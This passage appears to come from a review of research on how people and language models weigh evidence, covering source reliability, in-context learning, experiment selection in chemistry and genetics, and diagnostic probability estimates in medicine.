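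Examples cannot correct an assumption that an agent holds with complete certainty. An agent certain that signals are right 80% of the time will become sure of A if 60% of a million signals favour it, and will still predict that 80% of the next million will favour A. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a more sensible response. A department tells a university president that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there would impress the president more than three, but if a candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt the department's description of the journal.

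### Judging a source by what it says

When people can't check a source's claims against known answers, they may judge the source by how plausible its claims are. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) compared this method with checking outcomes and found conditions in which neither would help.

A model by Olsson, from the philosophy of testimony, makes the method precise. The agent considers a range of possible reliabilities for a source, with an average of M. A report in favour of a claim multiplies the claim's odds by M/(1 − M). It also shifts the range towards the reliabilities that would have made the report more probable, given the agent's prior beliefs.

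Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the Earth is flat. Its initial trust in a source averages 67%, with the same distribution as in the simulations by Hahn and colleagues. When a stranger says that the Earth is flat, the agent's belief in the claim rises to 2% and its trust in the stranger falls to 50%. When the stranger repeats the claim, belief hardly changes and trust falls to 41%. The agent now thinks the stranger is wrong more often than right, so a third repetition lowers its belief that the Earth is flat. That conclusion is reasonable here, but an agent that started with a false belief would come to distrust an honest source in the same way.

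The rule can also build trust that the source hasn't earned. With the source that has 90% odds of being good, the agent's belief reaches 96% after three supporting reports, instead of the correct 89%, and then keeps climbing. This happens because the agent judges the source by a belief that came from that source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability* that Olsson's model treats a source's reports as independent to keep the computation manageable. They compare it with another prominent model and argue that neither solves the basic problem of getting from testimony to trust without outside help.

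Hahn and colleagues (2024) studied agents that kept adjusting how much they trusted their sources. They put these agents into networks of 30, 60 or 90 members, where each could receive evidence from the world and hear from its neighbours. Other agents always assumed that every source was right 66% of the time. Their beliefs were about as accurate as those of the agents that adjusted their trust, even when the evidence from the world was actually right 55% or 75% of the time.

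The two strategies differed much more in polarisation, which Hahn and colleagues defined as a population with at least one agent above 99.9% confidence in the hypothesis and one below 0.1%. Agents with fixed trust never polarised if they worked alone. Agents that adjusted their trust sometimes did, and communication made this worse, especially in larger networks. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, shows that people can polarise just because they start with different views of a source's reliability, as the two agents that ended at 90% and 10% did, even if they don't judge evidence by their beliefs about the hypothesis.

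Judging a source by the plausibility of its claims can still be worthwhile. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) simulated this strategy and found that it beat fixed guesses about reliability when the agent's background knowledge was accurate enough, but failed systematically when conditions were bad. A language model knows a great deal about the shape of the Earth, so it can trust a source less for making an absurd claim about it. With an unpublished measurement, the model has no such knowledge to check the claim against.

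### Reliability from agreement

Several sources that answer the same questions can reveal each other's reliability, even if nobody ever learns the answers. Call a source's edge twice its reliability minus one, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfection an edge of 1. If two sources answer yes-or-no questions and err independently, then

> 2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

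Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, so their edges (the share right minus the share wrong) are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. An observer who knows none of this sees A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of each pair's edges, which are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The square of A's edge is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time.

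Agreement still doesn't show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. When there are only two possible answers, sources that are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time agree as often as sources that are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, so the observer has to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption is unnecessary when there are three or more possible answers, because wrong answers then tend to differ from one another while right answers match. The proof requires at least three sources whose reliability differs from chance. It also assumes that each source is equally reliable on every question, and that errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong answers.

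They tested the idea on nine small language models and 1,560 questions. An algorithm estimated each model's reliability from the pattern of answers alone and used the estimates to weight the models' answers. The weighted answers were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a simple majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. Weights fitted to the correct answers reached 76.2%.

But the models made the same mistakes more often than independent sources would, and shared mistakes can make this method's estimates badly wrong. Suppose that in the earlier example B is also right only 60% of the time, and C copies everything B says. A then agrees with each of them on 58% of questions, and they always agree with each other. The same formula gives B and C a reliability of 100% and lowers A's from 90% to 58%.

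Rozza and colleagues had a less extreme result, and their weights clearly improved the answers. But the algorithm gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, when only 76.9% were right. It could use agreement to estimate roughly how the sources compared, but the assumption that they were independent made the combined evidence look far too strong. A calculation outside the models produced these estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could work them out from a prompt.

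### Coin flips in the prompt

A list of coin flips is one of the easiest places to see whether examples change a model's beliefs, because every flip is itself an outcome and the list's source is not in doubt. Gupta and colleagues first asked several open models to continue sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and all of them favoured heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never landed on heads.

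Examples worked much better than the statement. Three flips were enough to bring Llama 3.1 8B's predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, though they still didn't match it after 100. Larger Pythia models learned no better from the flips than smaller ones.

These examples corrected the models' prior belief that coins favour heads. They didn't need to correct a default assumption about how strongly each flip counts as evidence. To test whether examples can do that, an experimenter would have to change how informative each flip is, for example by having an unreliable witness report it, and then see whether examples changed the weight the model gave to later reports.

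Gupta and colleagues also used a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A Bayesian calculation fitted the models' predictions better if each new flip reduced the weight of the older ones by a constant factor, γ. The total weight of the evidence then can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) flips, which would be 20 flips if γ were 0.95, however long the prompt.

Such forgetting helps a learner adapt to change. With a γ of 0.95, a learner's estimate would fall from 75% to 50% about 13 flips after the coin changed, whereas a learner that remembered every flip equally would need 50. Forgetting also gradually reduces the influence of a wrong starting belief. But if the coin never changes, the estimate keeps fluctuating however many flips the learner sees.

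### Finding a known task or learning a new one

Examples can show a model which familiar task it faces, or they can teach it an unfamiliar one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives both effects from a single Bayesian calculation. In its setup, the training tasks are linear functions that fall into groups, each with its own typical slope and inputs. Examples make some groups more probable than others, which amounts to retrieving a known task, and they shift the expected slope within each group, which amounts to learning a new one. Under fairly mild assumptions, retrieval dominates with few examples and learning with many.

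A few examples can therefore be worse than none. Suppose half of the training tasks have slopes near +1 and inputs near +1, and the other half have slopes near −1 and inputs near −1. A new task has a slope of 0.6, but its inputs are all −1. The inputs point to the wrong group:

| Examples | Expected slope | Distance from 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.59 | 1.19 |
| 4 | −0.67 | 1.27 |
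| 16 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

(Here slopes vary within a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average input of a task with one of 0.25. Single inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in the outputs has one of 2. The average output matches the true slope exactly.)

Lin and Lee offer this as an explanation for cases in which a language model's error first rises and then falls as the prompt gets longer. It also shows that a model with a higher default noise level needs more examples to drop a wrongly retrieved task. If the outputs in training had been half as noisy, the model would have reached 0.28 after 16 examples instead of 64.

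Wrong labels are a good way to tell retrieval from learning. Lin and Lee cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that models did nearly as well when the examples in the prompt had random labels. If a model only needs to recognise that it should sort reviews into positive and negative, the reviews and the label words may be enough. Lin and Lee also cite Pan and colleagues (2023), who kept the labelling correct but replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1. The model had to learn what each symbol meant, and it did better when it was larger or the prompt was longer. Model size and prompt length made no such difference with random labels.

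Lin and Lee's theory predicts that random labels become harmful once the prompt is long enough for the model to start learning from them. They found this effect in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and suggest that earlier experiments missed it by using too few examples.

Labels that are consistently flipped are different from random ones, because they are as informative as correct labels once a model notices. How soon it should notice depends on how accurate it expects labels to be. Suppose a model gives odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of ordinary labels over flipped ones, and the same odds over random ones. It needs this many examples before the alternative becomes equally probable:

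| Label accuracy the model expects | If the labels are flipped | If the labels are random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | About 18 |
| 60% | 23 | About 450 |

A model that ignores ten flipped labels might have a strong prior for the usual meaning of "positive", or it might assume by default that labels are weak evidence because they are often wrong. Testing it with both flipped and random labels could distinguish these explanations. In a simple calculation, a model that assumes labels are 90% accurate needs about four times as many random labels as flipped ones to abandon the usual meaning, and a model that assumes 60% accuracy needs about twenty times as many. These ratios don't depend on the model's prior odds.

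### Learning from earlier tasks in the prompt

In *meta-in-context learning*, earlier tasks in a prompt change how a model learns from the examples in later ones. The earlier tasks could correct a default assumption about the strength of evidence more directly than examples from the current task, because solved tasks show how large the errors were.

In the earlier problem of guessing a number when the noise variance is equally likely to be 1 or 9, a Bayesian gave a single measurement of 1 a compromise weight of 0.36. That weight changes if the prompt first shows three finished tasks, each with its measurement and the true number. The true number is different in every task, so only the noise level carries over to the new one. If the errors in the finished tasks are typical in size for a variance of 9, they favour that variance by about 6,000 to 1, and the weight on the new measurement falls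 to the correct 0.10. If the errors are typical for a variance of 1, they favour it by only 7 to 1, but that is enough to raise the weight to 0.47, close to the correct 0.50.

A model can do this only if it has learned that noise levels vary, which is why it helps to train on tasks with different amounts of noise. The finished tasks also have to include their answers. In the urn experiment, most models' estimates of the reporter's reliability ended up close to the true value once they had such answers. Feedback within a prompt can therefore correct an assumed reliability, at least when the feedback is immediate and the source stays the same. People often do worse, as the octopus experiments showed.

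### When a longer context doesn't help

Bayesian updating gives an observation the same weight whether it is old or new and however long the prompt is, but language models often don't. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games. In one game, the opponent was one of two types, each choosing between two moves with fixed probabilities. If one type plays move A 70% of the time and the other 40%, every A favors the first type by a likelihood ratio of 1.75, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15.

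The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated them from the models' internal activity. They computed the same coherence coefficient that Imran and colleagues used, the correlation between actual and correct changes in log-odds. The internal beliefs were more coherent than the stated ones at first, but their coherence fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game. The stated beliefs became less coherent too, so a fault in reading the internal activity can't explain the whole decline.

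In the two-move game, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little in later ones. An agent with one default strength for evidence would make the same mistake in every round, so this looks more like a problem with using a long history. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and the middle moves were the hardest.

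More context can also hurt when the underlying rule changes. In *AdaExploreBench* by Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), an agent has to work out a hidden rule for choosing among four actions in settings such as healthcare and finance. It can try out cases it designs, and it sees how well its choices score. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced by another and the effect of a second factor is reversed, without the agent being told.

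Six of the eight models learned enough to do clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores then dropped by an average of 27 points and never fully recovered. The researchers asked agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. In 36.3% of eligible episodes the two descriptions were identical. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. (Some of these agents may not have clung to an old belief. If an agent never discovered the factor that changed, it had nothing to revise.)

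Forcing agents to try more cases raised the average number tried from 34 to 54 but lowered their scores by 2 points. Leaving finished cases and their results in view raised scores by 9.4 points on average, so most agents could learn from useful evidence but were bad at finding it. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra evidence and ran far fewer tests of its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that models can be misled by old cases they no longer check.

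Agents had particular trouble with the factor that reversed direction. In 17.7% of episodes they recognised that one factor had replaced another but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% they recognised the reversal but missed the replacement. A new factor can attract attention because it didn't matter before, whereas a reversed factor matters as much as it did, so an agent has to know its direction before and after to notice the change.

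## Weighing experimental results in scientific discovery

When a chemist gets a poor yield from one combination of ingredients, the result is some evidence against every similar combination, but nobody can calculate how much. A language model that chooses experiments has the same difficulty. ProteinWorld's prompt gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis, but this model's prompt doesn't, so the model has to judge how far a few noisy results should change what it learned in training.

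### Searching for the best combination

Akke, Yang and colleagues tested this in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They used seven existing datasets, covering two chemical reactions, two proteins, self-assembling peptides, molecules for solar cells and metal catalysts. One reaction has 1,728 possible combinations of base, ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst), solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model chose five combinations, and the researchers looked up the yields and added them to the prompt. For the protein datasets, which had about 150,000 combinations each, the model chose ten per round.

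The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model worked with three prompts that contained less and less chemistry:

| Prompt | What the model saw |
| --- | --- |
| Default | The reaction, the names of the ingredients and their properties |
| Alias | A general description and the properties, with labels such as "ligand_1" for names |
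| Blind | An abstract puzzle with options such as "birch" and "Lamborghini" |

(Amino acids kept their names in the alias prompt, because models could easily identify them from their properties.)

The models didn't state probabilities, so the researchers estimated their beliefs in two ways. First, GPT-5-mini read each model's written reasoning and judged how likely the model thought each ingredient was to be part of the best combination. Second, the researchers calculated how often each ingredient appeared in the experiments the model chose, then moved these frequencies closer to equal (about 70% of the way for a choice among 12 ligands). The two estimates correlated at 0.76 across 13,484 pieces of reasoning. Neither estimate can represent a belief that a ligand works well only at high temperatures. The researchers also left the metal catalysts out of this analysis because beliefs about mixtures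 were too hard to determine.

They then compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, and checked whether high beliefs predictably fell. By both tests, the models overreacted to new results under all three prompts. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first round of results as later. A large first step can be reasonable because the first results are often the most informative, but here the movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty.

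The models overreacted about as much when the options were cars and trees as when they were real chemicals, so the cause probably isn't something they learned specifically about chemical evidence. It also isn't the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, though the models in that study were reasoning without receiving new evidence.

### Why noise looks like overreaction

Any error in reading a model's beliefs will make the model look less rational than it is. Suppose an agent's true belief stays at 50%, but the judge reads it as 60% in one round and 45% in the next. The readings moved although the agent learned nothing, and the high reading was followed by a lower one, so both tests would count this as overreaction.

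Akke and colleagues calculate how large the effect is. If the reading errors have a variance of σ², a rational agent will appear to have

> excess movement per round = 2σ²
>
> slope = −σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

A typical error of 10 percentage points produces a false excess movement of 0.02 per round. In the first section's example, an agent that really did overreact had an excess of only 0.005. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the same error produces a false slope of −0.2.

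To correct the slope, the researchers use the reading from one round earlier:

> corrected slope = covariance of next change and previous reading / covariance of current and previous readings

The error in the previous reading is unrelated to the errors in the next two, so for a rational agent it can't predict the change between them.

The researchers correct the measured movement in beliefs by looking for reversals, because an error that raises one change in belief lowers the next by the same amount. A Bayesian's successive changes are otherwise uncorrelated, so the product of two successive changes averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the error. Multiplying this average by −2 gives the movement that error adds per change, which the researchers subtract.

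They checked the corrections on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent whose beliefs they had deliberately blurred:

| Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope | −0.035 | +0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

The language models still overreacted after the corrections. The correction for movement may even hide some real overreaction, because an agent that overreacts and then backtracks also produces reversals.

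But both corrections assume that errors in the extracted beliefs average zero and don't carry over from one round to the next. If the judge mistook a plan to keep testing a ligand for confidence in that ligand, the error could last several rounds and then fade, which would still look like overreaction after the corrections. The extracted beliefs were also overconfident when compared with the full datasets, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. Their evidence that the models overreact is therefore stronger than their evidence of how much.

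Noise of this kind doesn't undermine the finding of entrenchment by He and colleagues. It pushes slopes down, and theirs were positive.

### What chemical knowledge was worth

The researchers scored each campaign on how quickly it found good combinations. Compared with the blind prompt, chemical knowledge helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. Models given the full description beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides but fell short on the other datasets. Across all the datasets, no combination of prompt and reasoning mode clearly beat even the average statistical method.

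Sometimes knowledge did harm. In one reaction, the best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh, while the best-known ligand for reactions of this type is X-Phos. Two public collections of training text mention X-Phos 435 times and CgMe-PPh not once. GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on whether it saw the names:

| Prompt | Share of experiments with X-Phos | Share with CgMe-PPh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 63% | 6% |
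| Blind | 12% | 49% |

This is a wrong prior over hypotheses. A model can overreact to every result it sees and still keep such a prior, because it rarely runs the experiment that would correct the prior. In a fifth of its campaigns with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh in its reasoning.

Models were generally poor at exploring. They talked about exploring in 92% of their reasoning and usually tried what they said they would, but their choices stayed close to combinations they had already tested. An instruction to consider the whole range of candidates barely changed this. A statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate helped somewhat.

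The largest change came when the researchers kept the tool but removed the list of past results from the prompt, so models could learn from those results only through the tool. Models then sought out uncertain candidates about as much as a standard statistical method does. Their performance didn't clearly improve or worsen, perhaps because searching close to the best known combination works well on some datasets.

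Akke and colleagues think the list causes both the overreaction and the lack of exploration, because models can't reason beyond the data in front of them. However, they didn't measure whether removing the list also reduced the overreaction. An agent whose beliefs perfectly matched the strength of the evidence would also stay close to its best results if it cared only about the next batch. And without the list, the tool does much of the interpretation, so more exploration doesn't mean that the model itself weighs the results better.

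### Do models use the results at all?

An earlier study, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), found that models ignored experimental results. (Rushil Gupta led this study, and Ritwik Gupta led the one on coin flips.) The models searched for genes that produce a particular effect in human cells when switched off. Each dataset covers more than 18,000 genes. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes and was told which ones were hits. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the results so they no longer matched the right genes.

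Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about as many hits either way:

| Dataset | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results | Hits from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IL2 | 59 | 58 | 24 |
| IFNG | 79 | 79 | 26 |
| Carnevale | 44 | 42 | 35 |
| Sanchez | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| Sanchez Down | 52 | 58 | 35 |

The model did much better than chance on the first two datasets, so it had some useful information about genes, but seeing the experimental results didn't detectably improve its performance. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, didn't consistently do worse when the results were shuffled either.

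Some of the conflict with Akke and colleagues probably comes from differences between the models. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested newer models on genetic screens. It left the list of tested genes in the prompt but hid which ones were hits, and every model did worse. This outcome was the opposite of Akke and colleagues', although the task and score were of the same kind. Akke and colleagues shuffled the results instead of hiding them, but that difference is unlikely to explain the conflict. Shuffled results are misleading, so they should hurt a model that uses them at least as much as missing results would, unless the model notices that they make no sense.

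The tasks differ too. In a chemical reaction, one yield is evidence about every other combination with the same ligand. In a genetic screen, a result for one gene is evidence about another only if the two are biologically related, and the model has to know that. Still, there was something to learn. A Gaussian process, working from Llama's own internal representations of the genes, found 148 hits in the IL2 dataset, while Llama found 39. (On IFNG, the same method did slightly worse than random choice.)

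A model can respond to results without finding more hits, so the choice of measure also matters. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) measured the response directly, in the unrelated task of choosing training settings for neural networks that solve physics equations. A control experiment shuffled each score together with its training diagnostics. In all 18 cases, the model's proposals changed more than they normally varied between repeated attempts. This shows that the feedback affected the model's choices, but not that it improved them.

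Even a fairly recent model may not detectably benefit from repeated feedback. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026), Claude Opus 5 managed a statistical model that predicted how well protein variants work. It could revise the model and choose which variants to measure over six rounds of 96 measurements. Across 36 datasets, this did no detectably better than a single recommendation in the first round. Giving Opus 5 one overall score instead of a detailed report also made almost no difference. The intervals were too wide to rule out a small benefit. Opus 5's revisions helped when a fixed rule chose the measurements, but the researchers didn't test whether repeated feedback was responsible.

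Akke and colleagues have another explanation for Gupta and colleagues' result. Shuffling the results leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a model that sticks to the listed genes might search in much the same way. If that's right, some apparent overreaction to results could be a reaction to which candidates are listed. Shuffling the results and then measuring beliefs would distinguish the two, but neither study reports such a test.

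### Trusting a single reading

Experimenters who know the noise level can test how much a model trusts a single measurement. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) allowed models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. Each measurement had an error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. If two variants have true values of 8.0 and 7.5 and each is measured once, the worse one scores higher about 27% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each reduces this to 11%.

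A model could spend each measurement on a new variant or on repeating an old one. These are the results for an artificial set of variants, the best of which had a value of 8.76:

| Model | Measurements spent on repeats | True value of final choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
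| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The first three models seem to have repeated measurements because they couldn't generate enough new variants to try, rather than because they assumed too much noise. Even when the readings were exact, they spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Giving them a summary of each variant's readings hardly changed this share, while giving them a list of untried variants reduced it in all three.

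Gemini 3.1 Pro is more likely to have misjudged the evidence. It often based its final choice on a single reading, and the highest of many single readings is probably high partly by luck. It lost 0.38 by not choosing the best variant it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the simple rule. When the researchers replaced its last round with repeat measurements of its top variants, this recovered only about a quarter of that loss.

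### What persuades a model

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to assign probabilities to hypotheses and checked those probabilities against real experiments. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, covers how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants affect which traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line.

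The model does not see the experiment that settles the hypothesis. It sees up to 16 other results, one at a time, and gives a new probability after each. Experts ranked these results by relevance. For the drug hypotheses, they ranked results for the same drug in other cells highest, followed by drugs that work in the same way, then other drugs in the same cells. More than a third of the results in these pools are deliberately unrelated to the hypothesis, and a third of the pools contain no conclusive related result.

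The researchers measure how much each result persuaded the model with

> weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(new odds / old odds)

The deciban is the unit for weight of evidence, and 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10. A result that moves a model's probability from 20% to 40% has a weight of 4.3 decibans for that model. The true strength of the evidence may differ from the weight the model gave it.

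Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one more probable about three-quarters of the time. But their average squared errors were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low.

Much of this may come from the prior over hypotheses. Only about 9% of the original drug measurements show a significant effect, but Igoe and colleagues chose hypotheses so that half were true. A model whose prior reflects how rarely drugs affect a given gene will start with too low a probability. Opus 5 did worst on the drug hypotheses, with an error of 0.34, and best on the genetic ones, with an error of 0.20. The genetic hypotheses come from a catalogue of mostly confirmed associations. Telling models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate on average, but made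 the models worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

To test the size of the updates separately, the researchers compared large updates with near-zero ones that started from similar beliefs. If an update of 10 decibans is the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times as high after it as after a near-zero update. They summarise this as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. All the models had slopes below 1. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied its odds by 10, it should have multiplied them by only 1.35. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher slopes, but below the 0.89 of a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on such problems.

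Noise is a problem here too, because a model's stated probability varies from one attempt to the next, which makes its updates look larger than they are. Igoe and colleagues point this out but don't correct for it, so the slopes exaggerate the overreaction of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by an unknown amount. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because another version of Qwen3, trained to give the same answer every time, still had a slope of 0.41. The slope also depends most on the largest updates, so it can't show whether models overreact to weak results and underreact to strong ones, as people did with cards.

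On average, supporting results raised the models' probabilities, opposing results lowered them, and inconclusive results had little effect, as they should. But the models agreed less well with the experts about how relevant each result was. In the drug tasks, all the models gave too little weight to drugs that work in the same way, and Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across the genome than to specific measurements of the gene in question. Igoe and colleagues allow that the experts' ranking could be wrong in places.

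Being easily persuaded didn't make a model accurate. After 16 results, Qwen3 without reasoning had the largest squared error, even though it moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.4 decibans on average. Opus 5 moved by only 1.4 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Its individual updates must have largely cancelled out, either because the results conflicted or because much of the movement was random.

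Models that weighed results better didn't necessarily choose better experiments. When the researchers asked models directly which hidden result to reveal next, the version of Qwen3 with the slope of 0.89 chose no better than the others.

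## Weighing test results and news in medicine and forecasting

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and a test for it comes back positive. If a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of 53%. If the ratio is only 1.5, the probability rises to 14%. A doctor or model that treats every positive result as having a ratio of 3 will estimate 25% in both cases.

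How much this error harms a patient depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug helps a sick patient four times as much as it harms a healthy one. The drug is then worth giving when the chance of disease is above 20%. If that chance is estimated at 25% for both patients, both would get it. That's the right decision after the strong test, but patients with the weak result would be better off as a group without the drug, because six out of seven of them don't have the disease. An operation might be risky enough to be worthwhile only above 40%, and then neither patient would get it, although the one with the strong result should.

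### Wrong starting points and wrong weights

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each of four imaginary patients, respondents estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that the person used, knowingly or not. The researchers took the correct figures from published evidence.

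Most of the answers were far too high, but not always for the same reason. One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever and a cough, and the test was a chest X-ray for pneumonia. Another was a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain but no risk factors, and the test was an exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart). The table shows what the probability would be after a positive result if practitioners had made only one of the two possible mistakes:

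| Starting probability | Weight of the test | Pneumonia | Cardiac ischaemia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 46–65% | 2–11% |
| Practitioners' | Correct | 91% | 18–23% |
| Correct | Practitioners' | 62–78% | 18–49% |
| Practitioners' | Practitioners' | 95% | 70% |

(The middle rows combine the survey's median answers with the published figures.)

Practitioners overestimated the probability of pneumonia mainly because they put it at 80% before the test, when it should have been 25–42%. Their starting estimate for ischaemia was also too high, but giving the test too much weight probably contributed more to the error. They treated a positive stress test as having a likelihood ratio of 21, when the true ratio is between 2.0 and 2.7.

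Practitioners made the opposite mistake with negative mammograms. A negative result should divide the odds of breast cancer by at least four, but the median practitioner didn't change their estimate.

In 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same cases to GPT-4, 100 times each. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated this with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Their median answers imply these likelihood ratios for a positive result:

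| Test | True ratio | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Chest X-ray | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Urine culture | 9 | 9 | 26 | 51 |
| Mammogram | 13–33 | 44 | 6.0 | 9.6 |

GPT-4 put the woman with chest pain at a 2.5% chance of ischaemia before the stress test, which is within the correct range, but its estimate after a positive result was 69%, which is too high. o1-preview largely corrected this error, with an estimate of 11% after the positive result. For pneumonia, however, its estimate before the X-ray was still too high, and it gave the X-ray about three times the correct likelihood ratio.

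Two errors can also cancel each other out. GPT-4's initial estimate of the probability of breast cancer was about five times too high, but it then gave the positive mammogram too little weight, so its final answer of 8% was within the correct range of 3–9%.

Both models gave the weak X-ray too much weight and the strong mammogram too little, as they would if they assumed every test was equally strong. But the urine culture doesn't fit this pattern, since both models overreacted to it even though it is fairly strong evidence. Rodman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 probably took a urinary tract infection for granted because the question mentioned one, although the patient had bacteria in his urine without symptoms of an infection. With only four tests, it's hard to tell whether the models used a default strength or made a separate mistake about each test.

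The model's poor probability estimates didn't prevent it from making good diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1, the full version of the model, the records of 79 real emergency patients. Using only the information available when a nurse first assessed each patient, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 66% of cases, compared with 54% and 48% for two experienced doctors. Naming the most likely disease requires ranking diseases well, but deciding whether to operate also requires knowing how likely the disease is.

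### New information as a case unfolds

In a script concordance test, a doctor or model reads about a patient, learns one more fact and says how much that fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. A panel of experts sets the correct answers. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* turned this format into a public benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8%, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*.

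The models beat medical students but did worse than qualified doctors. Pittman reports in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that they often failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing, and that they moved too far towards extreme answers. Both mistakes look like overreaction to weak evidence. However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can also misjudge the strength of evidence. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, qualified doctors gave a positive stress test a ratio about eight times the correct one.

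Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used records of 2,000 intensive-care patients instead of written cases. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then kept the model's previous estimate fixed and altered the patient's breathing measurements. The figures show how far Qwen3-8B's estimate moved, in percentage points:

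| Size of the change | Breathing gets worse | Breathing gets better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtle | +16 | −12 |
| Moderate | +31 | −19 |
| Strong | +45 | −26 |

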